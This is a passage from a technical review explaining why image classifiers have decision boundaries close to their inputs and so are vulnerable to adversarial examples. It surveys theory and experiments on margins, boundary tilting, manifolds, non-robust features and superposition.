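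The finer labels alone don't guarantee this. Li and colleagues construct another network that classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but each of its units mixes its own centre with the sum of all the centres in the class. Input changes of order √(d/k) still make it misclassify on the two-class task. Gradient descent doesn't converge to this network, so here its implicit bias makes the classifier more robust.

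They also tested the idea on two image tasks, telling even MNIST digits from odd ones and separating two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. For each task, they trained ResNet-18 networks with either the two labels or all ten, then compared them on the two-class problem. The networks trained with ten labels kept more of their accuracy under a standard PGD attack. But ten labels are far from enough on real data, since the fragile CIFAR-10 classifier that Paiton and colleagues measured was trained with all ten. If averaging explains that classifier's errors, it must happen among features within a class, and the dataset has no labels for those features.

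### Changing the hidden unit

Min and Vidal changed the hidden units and kept the two labels. Their unit, called pReLU, computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length one, the output is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A larger p therefore makes a unit respond mainly to inputs close to the direction of w. Doubling all the weights, including the outgoing ones, still multiplies the network's score by four, so the network remains homogeneous of degree two.

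Min and Vidal show that when training starts from very small weights, the units' weight vectors first turn towards certain directions while they are still short, and then grow. In a ReLU network, all the examples that activate a unit pull it with about the same strength, so it turns towards the average of its class. In a pReLU network, the pull of each example is proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of its cosine with the unit. If a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another, the two pull equally when p = 1. When p = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, and its advantage grows as the unit turns towards it.

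The new unit also changes which solution has the smallest weights. If a class has 50 orthogonal centres of length one, their average direction has a cosine of 1/√50 with each. A single unit pointing in that direction needs a product of incoming norm and outgoing weight equal to 50^(p/2) to output 1 on every centre. Fifty separate units, one per centre, need a product of 1 each, or 50 in total.

| p | One averaging unit | Fifty separate units |
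|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 354 | 50 |

With ReLU units, averaging needs much smaller weights than separate units do. At p = 2 the two solutions need weights of equal size, and above 2 separate units need smaller ones. A bias towards small weights can therefore favour either solution, depending on how the network turns weights into a function.

In 2024 Min and Vidal had proved only parts of this account, such as the robustness of the two candidate classifiers and the early turning of the units. They completed the proof for pReLU in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), where GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, the same kind of clustered data. When the centres have length one, an adversary who can change inputs by √2/2, half the distance between two centres, can make any classifier wrong on at least the smaller class's share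 of inputs. In high dimensions, a rule that picks the nearest centre can withstand changes arbitrarily close to that length. So can a pReLU network trained by gradient flow on clean data with p above 2, if the clusters are tight enough. For 100 clusters with centres of length 100, such a network can withstand changes of nearly 71, compared with 10 for the averaging network.

Their simulation had 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Training did not produce a robust classifier with a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh units or logistic regression. A pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the most robust classifier possible.

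The evidence from real images is more limited. In the 2024 experiments, raising p made networks that classified MNIST digits as even or odd more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the gain must have a different cause from the one in the theorem. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer kept more distinct patterns within each class, since its outputs filled more dimensions than a ReLU network's.

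### What the theorems cover

All the theorems about fragile and robust solutions concern networks with a single hidden layer and distances in the ℓ2 norm.

| Result | Hidden units | Data | Training | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | ReLU | Few, nearly orthogonal inputs | Gradient flow, logistic or exponential loss | Close to training inputs |
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU | Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres | Gradient flow, logistic or exponential loss | Close to new inputs |
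| Li and colleagues, two labels | ReLU | Clusters with orthogonal centres | Gradient descent, logistic loss, small start | Close to new inputs |
| Li and colleagues, cluster labels | ReLU | Clusters with orthogonal centres | Gradient descent, cross-entropy, small start | Far from new inputs |
| Min and Vidal, 2025 | pReLU, p > 2 | Tight clusters with orthogonal centres | Gradient flow, squared loss, small start | Nearly as far as possible |

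The last row concerns the squared loss because the late phase of training is easier to analyse with it, although Min and Vidal discuss an extension to the logistic loss. Lyu and Li's results on the normalised margin also cover deeper networks, but they cover ReLU networks only under gradient flow, because the proof for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth units. None of the theorems establishes how close the decision boundary lies to the inputs in a deep network trained on photographs, whose classes are not orthogonal clusters and may lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

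### Longer training on real digits

Lyu and Li ran an experiment that points the other way. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for up to 10,000 passes through the data. They left out bias terms after the first layer to make the network homogeneous, and raised the learning rate as the loss fell to keep the steps from shrinking. By the end, the loss was far too small for 64-bit arithmetic to represent, so they rewrote the calculation.

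| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^−10 | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^−15 | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^−20 | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^−120 | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^−882 | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

They then measured ℓ2 robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The network trained for 10,000 passes was clearly more robust than the one trained for 38, on both training and test images. On test images, the five networks differed noticeably only for changes larger than about 0.2. Most of the improvement came in the first 935 passes. After that, the normalised margin grew another 2.6-fold, but robustness at some sizes of change improved little or not at all.

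Lyu and Li suggest that the network's Lipschitz constant, measured with the weights scaled to norm one, also changed during training. If it rises along with the normalised margin, the lower bound on the input margin improves more slowly or not at all.

The experiment shows that a larger normalised margin can go with a larger input margin on real images. This doesn't contradict Vardi and colleagues, who compare the end of training with the best possible network, not with an earlier stage. It is also consistent with Mickisch and colleagues, who saw the boundary move closer to the data during training, because Lyu and Li first measured the margin after 38 passes, when their network already fitted every training image. The boundary may move closer while the network is learning to fit the data and retreat slowly afterwards, and few engineers train long enough to benefit from the retreat. None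 of these papers shows both phases in a single run.

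## What happens in directions in which the training data hardly vary?

The theorems about clusters attribute small margins to the way a network combines its training inputs. Another explanation concerns the directions in which those inputs hardly vary. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) measured this variation with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a dataset varies most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. In MNIST, the numbers are 86 and 153 out of 784. The images hardly differ in the remaining directions, so a loss computed on them depends little on how the boundary crosses those directions.

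### Tilting the boundary

If two training points of different classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a vertical boundary through the origin is at distance 1 from both. A nearly horizontal boundary through the origin also separates them, but a short vertical step takes either point across it. For example, the score 5x₁ gives the vertical boundary, and 5x₁ + 50x₂ gives a tilted one. Both give the points scores of −5 and 5, and so the same loss, but the tilted boundary is only 0.0995 from each point. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as a general explanation of adversarial examples, in which the data fill a thin sheet and the boundary crosses it at a shallow angle.

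Gradient descent wouldn't create this tilt by itself. Each update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, whose second coordinate is zero, so the weight on x₂ never changes. The tilt must come from something else, possibly an offset that all the training points share (as in the bound of Nar and colleagues), slight variation in the data, or the random starting weights.

Tanay and Griffin studied directions in which the data vary only slightly. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 9° to 81°, changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but a point on the main axis ends up at about a sixth of its former distance from the boundary.

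Experiments on handwritten digits suggest that linear classifiers tilt when they overfit. Support vector machines were trained to tell 3s from 7s with different strengths of regularisation, here a penalty on the size of the weights. With the strongest penalty, the weight vector was 4° away from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With the weakest, it was 83° away and dominated by directions in which the training data hardly vary. This second classifier made more errors on test images than the first, and tiny changes that looked like noise were enough to change its answer.

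Weak regularisation can bring the boundary much closer to the typical training point, even though a support vector machine that tolerates no training errors has the largest possible margin. That margin is only the distance to the nearest training point. Tanay and Griffin showed this with images whose right half was black in one class and white in the other, after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. A regularised classifier misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its weight vector stayed within 3° of the difference between the class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier got every noise image right, but its weight vector turned 87° away from that difference, which left the ordinary images close to the boundary. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches this second kind of solution when the data are separable.

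Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation helped only when it acted on pixel values. After they rescaled every principal component to equal variance, the best regularised classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10^−18 could fool it. The rescaling had magnified directions that contained only rounding errors. They suspected that overfitting also tilts the decision boundaries of deep networks, but Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to the data while test error was still falling.

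### Weights that training never changes

The weights of the support vector machines never moved into directions in which the training data don't vary. Melamed and colleagues show that a network can be fragile in those directions because its weights don't start at zero.

They consider a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Each incoming weight starts as a random number with variance 1/d, a standard choice, and the outgoing weights stay fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. The training data lie in a linear subspace and have no component in the ℓ directions perpendicular to it. As in the linear case, every update to a unit's incoming weights is a sum of training inputs, so the part of each weight vector in those ℓ directions keeps its random starting value, regardless of the labels or how long training lasts.

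Moving an input off the subspace changes the output through these leftover weights. With high probability, the slope of the output in the empty directions is at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where k is the number of units that the input switches on. Suppose that d is 3,072, that all but 216 directions are empty and that half the units are on. The slope is then at least 0.48. If it stayed the same along the way, a change of length about 10 would bring an output of 5 down to zero. An input whose coordinates have a typical size of 1 has length 55.

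A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. They add up the leftover weights of the units with negative outgoing weights and subtract those of the units with positive ones. Moving along this sum, or against it for the other class, flips the answer on any input in the subspace. The length required is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

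where N(x) is the output and k′ counts the active units whose outgoing weights oppose the current answer. If fixed shares of the directions are empty and of the units active, this length depends only on the output, while typical inputs have length √d. Cross-entropy's fading gradients also keep the output small at the nearest training points.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows only eight hidden units in the example above. With a quarter of the units active and opposed, the guaranteed length for an output of 5 is about 235, more than four times the length of the input. The proof therefore establishes how the effect scales but not how large it is in a practical network. It also covers only flat subspaces, and extending it to curved surfaces is an open problem.

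Cross-entropy is only part of this explanation. Training with any loss on the same data would leave the weights unchanged in directions in which the data hardly vary, though a loss that lets outputs grow faster would push the boundary farther from the data. Training indefinitely would also push it away, because the outputs keep growing while those weights stay fixed, but the outputs grow only logarithmically with training time.

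One direct remedy is to start with smaller weights, which reduces the slope in proportion. A starting standard deviation of 1/(d√2) keeps the slope below 1/√d. Another is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 2% of the leftover part remains after 78,000 steps.

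Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking these weights further moved the boundary farther away in the empty directions and made unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions. Since engineers often use weight decay as strong as in the example and still get fragile networks, leftover weights are probably only part of the explanation for real images.

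### The dimpled manifold

If real images lie near any simple shape, it is a curved surface, or manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes training near such a surface in two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, which the paper calls clinging. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep slope in the classifier's score perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because even a shallow dimple then changes the score a lot. On this view, an adversarial example lies just above or below the original image, on the other side of the dimpled boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because the shortest path across the boundary has little to do with the other class.

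They could watch a small network do this in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. Mickisch and colleagues used a different network and dataset and saw the distance rise in the first pass and then decline for a long time, so the two phases may not be general.

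Shamir and colleagues tested whether attacks leave the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, then restricted PGD attacks to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. The table gives the ℓ2 distance each attack needed, divided by the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column gives the ratio expected along the manifold if the output were linear and its slope pointed in a random direction.

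| Dataset | Perpendicular | Along the manifold | Along it, for a random slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold have to move the input much farther, as the model predicts. But a random slope would give much the same result, because the estimated manifold for CIFAR-10 has only 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, so almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the network is more sensitive to perpendicular directions than a random slope would make it.

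The estimated manifold is also crude relative to the size of an attack. The average reconstruction of a CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from the original, while an unrestricted attack needed to move the image only about 0.30. (The reported mean squared error implies a reconstruction distance closer to 0.55, which is still larger than the attack.) The measurements are compatible with dimples, but also with other explanations. Most published criticism targets the wider claim that adversarial examples come from leaving the manifold, and it rests on the experiments described below.

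### Why balls around training points cover too little

If the problem lies near the manifold, training on that region too might help. Adversarial training does this within a ball around each training image. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows that such balls can cover little of the region. A robust classifier has to be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even when the manifold has only two.

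If a point on the manifold is at distance a from the nearest training input, moving it ε away from the manifold puts it √(a² + ε²) from that input, and so outside the input's ball. In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, where points fall outside the balls in this way. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with training points on a square grid, just dense enough for the balls to cover the whole sheet, the paper's upper bound on the share of the tube covered is π/d, which is 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072.

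A network may still be right outside the balls, so they tested this on two parallel sheets at distance 2, using 450 training points and adversarial training with a budget of 1. That budget is severe, since no boundary can be more than 1 away from both sheets. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and with more empty dimensions, even smaller attacks were enough. Training on 6,498 points helped the network, but a nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with the original 450. The region that this classifier assigns to each training point is long in the empty directions, whereas a ball is equally wide in every direction. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaces the balls with constraints based on such regions, and reports competitive robustness on CIFAR-10.

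Empty dimensions also make ordinarily trained networks less robust. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell embedded two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in up to about 500 dimensions, robustness fell steadily as the number of dimensions grew. The evidence from image resolution is mixed. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, attacking a linear classifier took about the same change per pixel. However, they had added noise to every pixel, so the new directions weren't empty. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that robustness fell with resolution in larger experiments on image datasets. In one comparison, the mean squared change needed for an attack fell about fifteenfold between resolutions of 64 and 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the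 data or the networks.

### Margins measured direction by direction

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used a version of DeepFool to search for boundaries only in directions in which images hardly vary. The distances they found were often long, but they should be short if boundaries were close mainly in those directions.

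They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. One direction separates the classes and the other 99 contain only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly, with these distances to its boundary:

| Directions the search may use | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions among the 99 | 102 |
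| Three random directions among all 100 | 27.9 |

The boundary is closest in the direction that carries information about the label. The number of directions also matters. In the table, the search found a much shorter path to the boundary among 99 noise directions than among three. Shamir and colleagues compared a small set of directions with a very large one, which makes a short path easier to find in the large set.

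For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in bands of spatial frequency, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to fine detail. Natural images vary much less at high frequencies, so boundary tilting would suggest small margins there. On MNIST and ImageNet, however, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even. When they swapped the high and low frequencies in the images and trained new networks on the result, the pattern on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

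In another experiment, they created truly empty directions by removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, then trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on the filtered images. The margins in the removed directions became large, although according to the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, leftover weights should have kept the boundary close there. Continuing to train an existing network on the filtered images had a similar effect.

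The theorem concerns fully connected units, each with its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, and a small patch can vary in every direction even if the whole image cannot. Training can therefore change all of a filter's weights. This probably explains the difference, although weight decay may also contribute.

The artificial data also differ from the theorem's because they vary at random in some directions where the theorem's data don't vary at all. A network that responds to random variation makes errors, which the loss penalises, but without any variation the response causes no training errors. Weights left over from initialisation can explain why one direction fools a fully connected network on every input, and why smaller starting weights help. They can't explain why margins on ImageNet are smallest at low frequencies, where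 images vary most, and features that help to predict the label are a better explanation for that pattern.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. In line with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased a ResNet-50's margins on ImageNet most at high frequencies. But even before adversarial training, those margins were much larger than the changes it makes to the images, so the network hadn't been fragile at those frequencies.

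### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples don't use empty directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly: the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They first attacked the pixels directly. The nearest point on the manifold to an adversarial image was almost always the original image, so the attack left the manifold nearly at a right angle. As with the autoencoders, a random change would also leave at nearly a right angle, since these transformations span only a few of the 784 dimensions.

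They then attacked the settings used to generate a letter, rather than its pixels, so every result was still a genuine letter. These attacks also fooled the networks, though they were harder to find and usually changed more of the image. For images of handwritten characters and clothing, where a generative model approximated the true manifold, the attacks made recognisable changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

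Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. Training on examples that cause these errors improved clean accuracy. More training data also made the errors rarer, but did not by itself change how robust networks were to ordinary pixel attacks. A network can therefore become more accurate on real images while its boundary stays just as close to them in directions off the manifold.

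A classifier can have a small margin even when the training data vary in almost every direction. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Around any point, the data on its sphere vary in every direction except the radial one, yet they found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. They also proved that, for this dataset, any classifier with a given error rate has an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error. In high dimensions, even if a classifier is wrong on only a tiny share of a sphere, most points on that sphere must be close to an error.

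*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some lie on it. The paper examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, on or off the manifold. The number of dimensions varies between networks trained on the same images and correlates with robustness, and other training methods can reduce it.

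## Why does training pick up features that small perturbations can reverse?

In the artificial data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the boundary was closest to the inputs in the one direction that carries information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, base a general explanation on this kind of information, arguing that photographs contain patterns that predict the class in both training and new images but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using such patterns.

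### Useful features and robust features

Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), and the feature is useful if this is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst change within the budget for every input:

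average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness on clean data, but the second average is negative.

For example, let each class be a Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, centred at (1, 0.1) for label +1 and at (−1, −0.1) for label −1. The coordinates vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.02.

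| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 97.7% | over 99.9999% |
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Usefulness under changes of up to 0.2 | 0.72 | −0.98 |

With unlimited data, the score that minimizes cross-entropy is the log-odds of the label, 8x₁ + 500x₂. The second coordinate gets about sixty times the weight of the first because it is much less noisy. The boundary therefore passes only 0.116 from the centre of each class, whereas the boundary x₁ = 0 would be at distance 1. No classifier is more accurate on these data, so the small margin is not the result of a failure in training.

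Tanay and Griffin's tilted digit classifier had overfitted, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes like these, fitted by maximum likelihood. They prove that for a fixed total variance, an adversary who is penalised for the ℓ2 size of each change does the least damage when the variance is equal in all directions.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values wherever data occur. The two one-dimensional classifiers with boundaries at 0 and 0.9 were such a pair. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that a feature can also count as useful and non-robust by adding a useless, non-robust term to a useful, robust one. Ilyas and colleagues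 accept that their definition allows this, and base their argument on experiments whose results such features could not explain.

### Taking non-robust features out of the images

Their first experiment changes the training images but keeps the ordinary training procedure. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Since the starting image was chosen independently of that label, any pattern the robust network doesn't use should no longer predict the class.

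They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set of images with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All accuracies below are for the standard test images.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
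| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The third network was trained on unattacked images, yet it withstood about half of the attacks at a budget of 0.25. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no single component of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, produces fragile classifiers on every dataset.

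The robustness is real but limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment and measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. Against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, a network trained on images built with an ℓ∞-robust network had only 3.5% accuracy. They also found that the choice of data augmentation, such as random cropping, can make a large difference. The new images get their robustness from a network that was itself adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't remove the need for adversarial training.

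### Learning from the perturbations alone

The second experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. The ℓ2 size of the change was at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at most 3 on Restricted ImageNet. A person looking at the new dataset sees only wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "deer". They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

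One version used a random target for each image. The other gave each class a fixed target, the next class in the list.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, a second network could not learn to recognise real deer from them.

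This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, which shows that removing some patterns helps but not whether those patterns were useful. The version with fixed targets is more convincing than the one with random labels, as a two-class example from Engstrom and colleagues shows. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the target. With random labels, the average product of feature and new label is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it. A network could learn this weak correlation with a robust feature and use it to classify real images. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average is −0.9 after the attack, so a network that learns the visible feature will misclassify real images.

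Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. The classifier labelled 23.5% of the real test images correctly when trained on the version with random targets, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust traces. It got 6.8% when trained on the version with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing.

With the fixed targets, the two kinds of feature also predict different classes for a real test image. The new network had learned to predict the true class from the perturbations and the next class from the visible content. It gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset with an adversarially trained network instead, these figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. But the new network doesn't always rely more on the perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated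 the experiment with a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it gave the true class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4%.

Shared features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

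### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that not all adversarial examples are of this kind. Nakkiran's attack looks for a change that makes one network choose the target class while ten others, trained from different random starts, still choose the true class. It lowers the sum of the first network's loss for the target class and the ten networks' average loss for the true class. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The last column gives a new network's accuracy on real images after training on the perturbed images with fixed targets.

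| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The same photographs therefore have nearby adversarial examples that use predictive features and others that exploit quirks of a single network. Ordinary attacks tend to find the first kind. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, and that removing the quirks would still leave the examples that use features. Nakkiran's test used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the one Engstrom and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so its figures don't show how common the second kind is very close to an image.

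Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no intrinsically fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 could then change the network's answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but to fit the wrong labels it had to become very sensitive, so that small changes in the input caused large changes in the output. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the fragility disappears without wrong labels or overfitting. Measurements by Mickisch and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST showed that overfitting can't be the main cause everywhere.

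Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations matter. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labeled them with the network's wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unperturbed images alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labeled test set. Training on a network's wrong labels evidently passes on some of what that network learned. Wallace sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of this.

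Engstrom and colleagues answer that features must be what passes from one network to the other, and that useless features would not make the second network accurate. Nakkiran's perturbed images support this answer. Their labels match the attacked network's predictions as well as the labels of PGD's images do, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. What a new network learns therefore depends on the content of the perturbations, and not only on whether the labels match a trained network's predictions.

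### Do the features depend on how the network learns?

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They rebuilt both sets of images from the first experiment, one made with a robust network and the other with an ordinary network, and trained networks on each set in four ways. One method used labels and cross-entropy. The other three used no labels: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they put a linear classifier on top of it and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images.

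With labels, the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, scored 0.65 on this scale and the robust version scored 0.88. With diffusion, the non-robust version scored only 0.14, while the robust version scored 0.86. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive method gave 0.43 for the non-robust version and 0.79 for the robust one. Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between architectures trained in the same way, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

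Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, which is a weaker finding than their title suggests. For classifiers trained on labels, which are the ones whose small margins need explaining, these features do predict the class of new images. But the result is evidence against the idea that every learner will find the same non-robust features in a dataset. A dataset contains many fragile patterns, and the training method helps determine which ones a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this in 2019, when they wrote that some architectures might never learn such features.

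### Features that interfere with one another

A network could be fragile even if every feature it uses were robust on its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by assigning each feature a direction in its activation space. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once, and a negative bias can suppress what is left of it. But an adversary can slightly activate many features at once so that their interference adds up on the same target feature.

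In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. If the features were random unit vectors, two of them would typically have an inner product of about 0.22 in magnitude. A change to the input of length ε, spread over all 100 features, could then move one reconstructed feature by about 2.4ε while its output unit is on. Without this overlap between features, the most it could move is ε.

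The toy network packs in more features when each feature is present less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on features that were present between 10% and 100% of the time. The more features a network stored per unit, the larger the reconstruction error an attack could cause, except for a dip where features pair up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and the average interference in a robust network was about half that in a non-robust one.

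Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks on images also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

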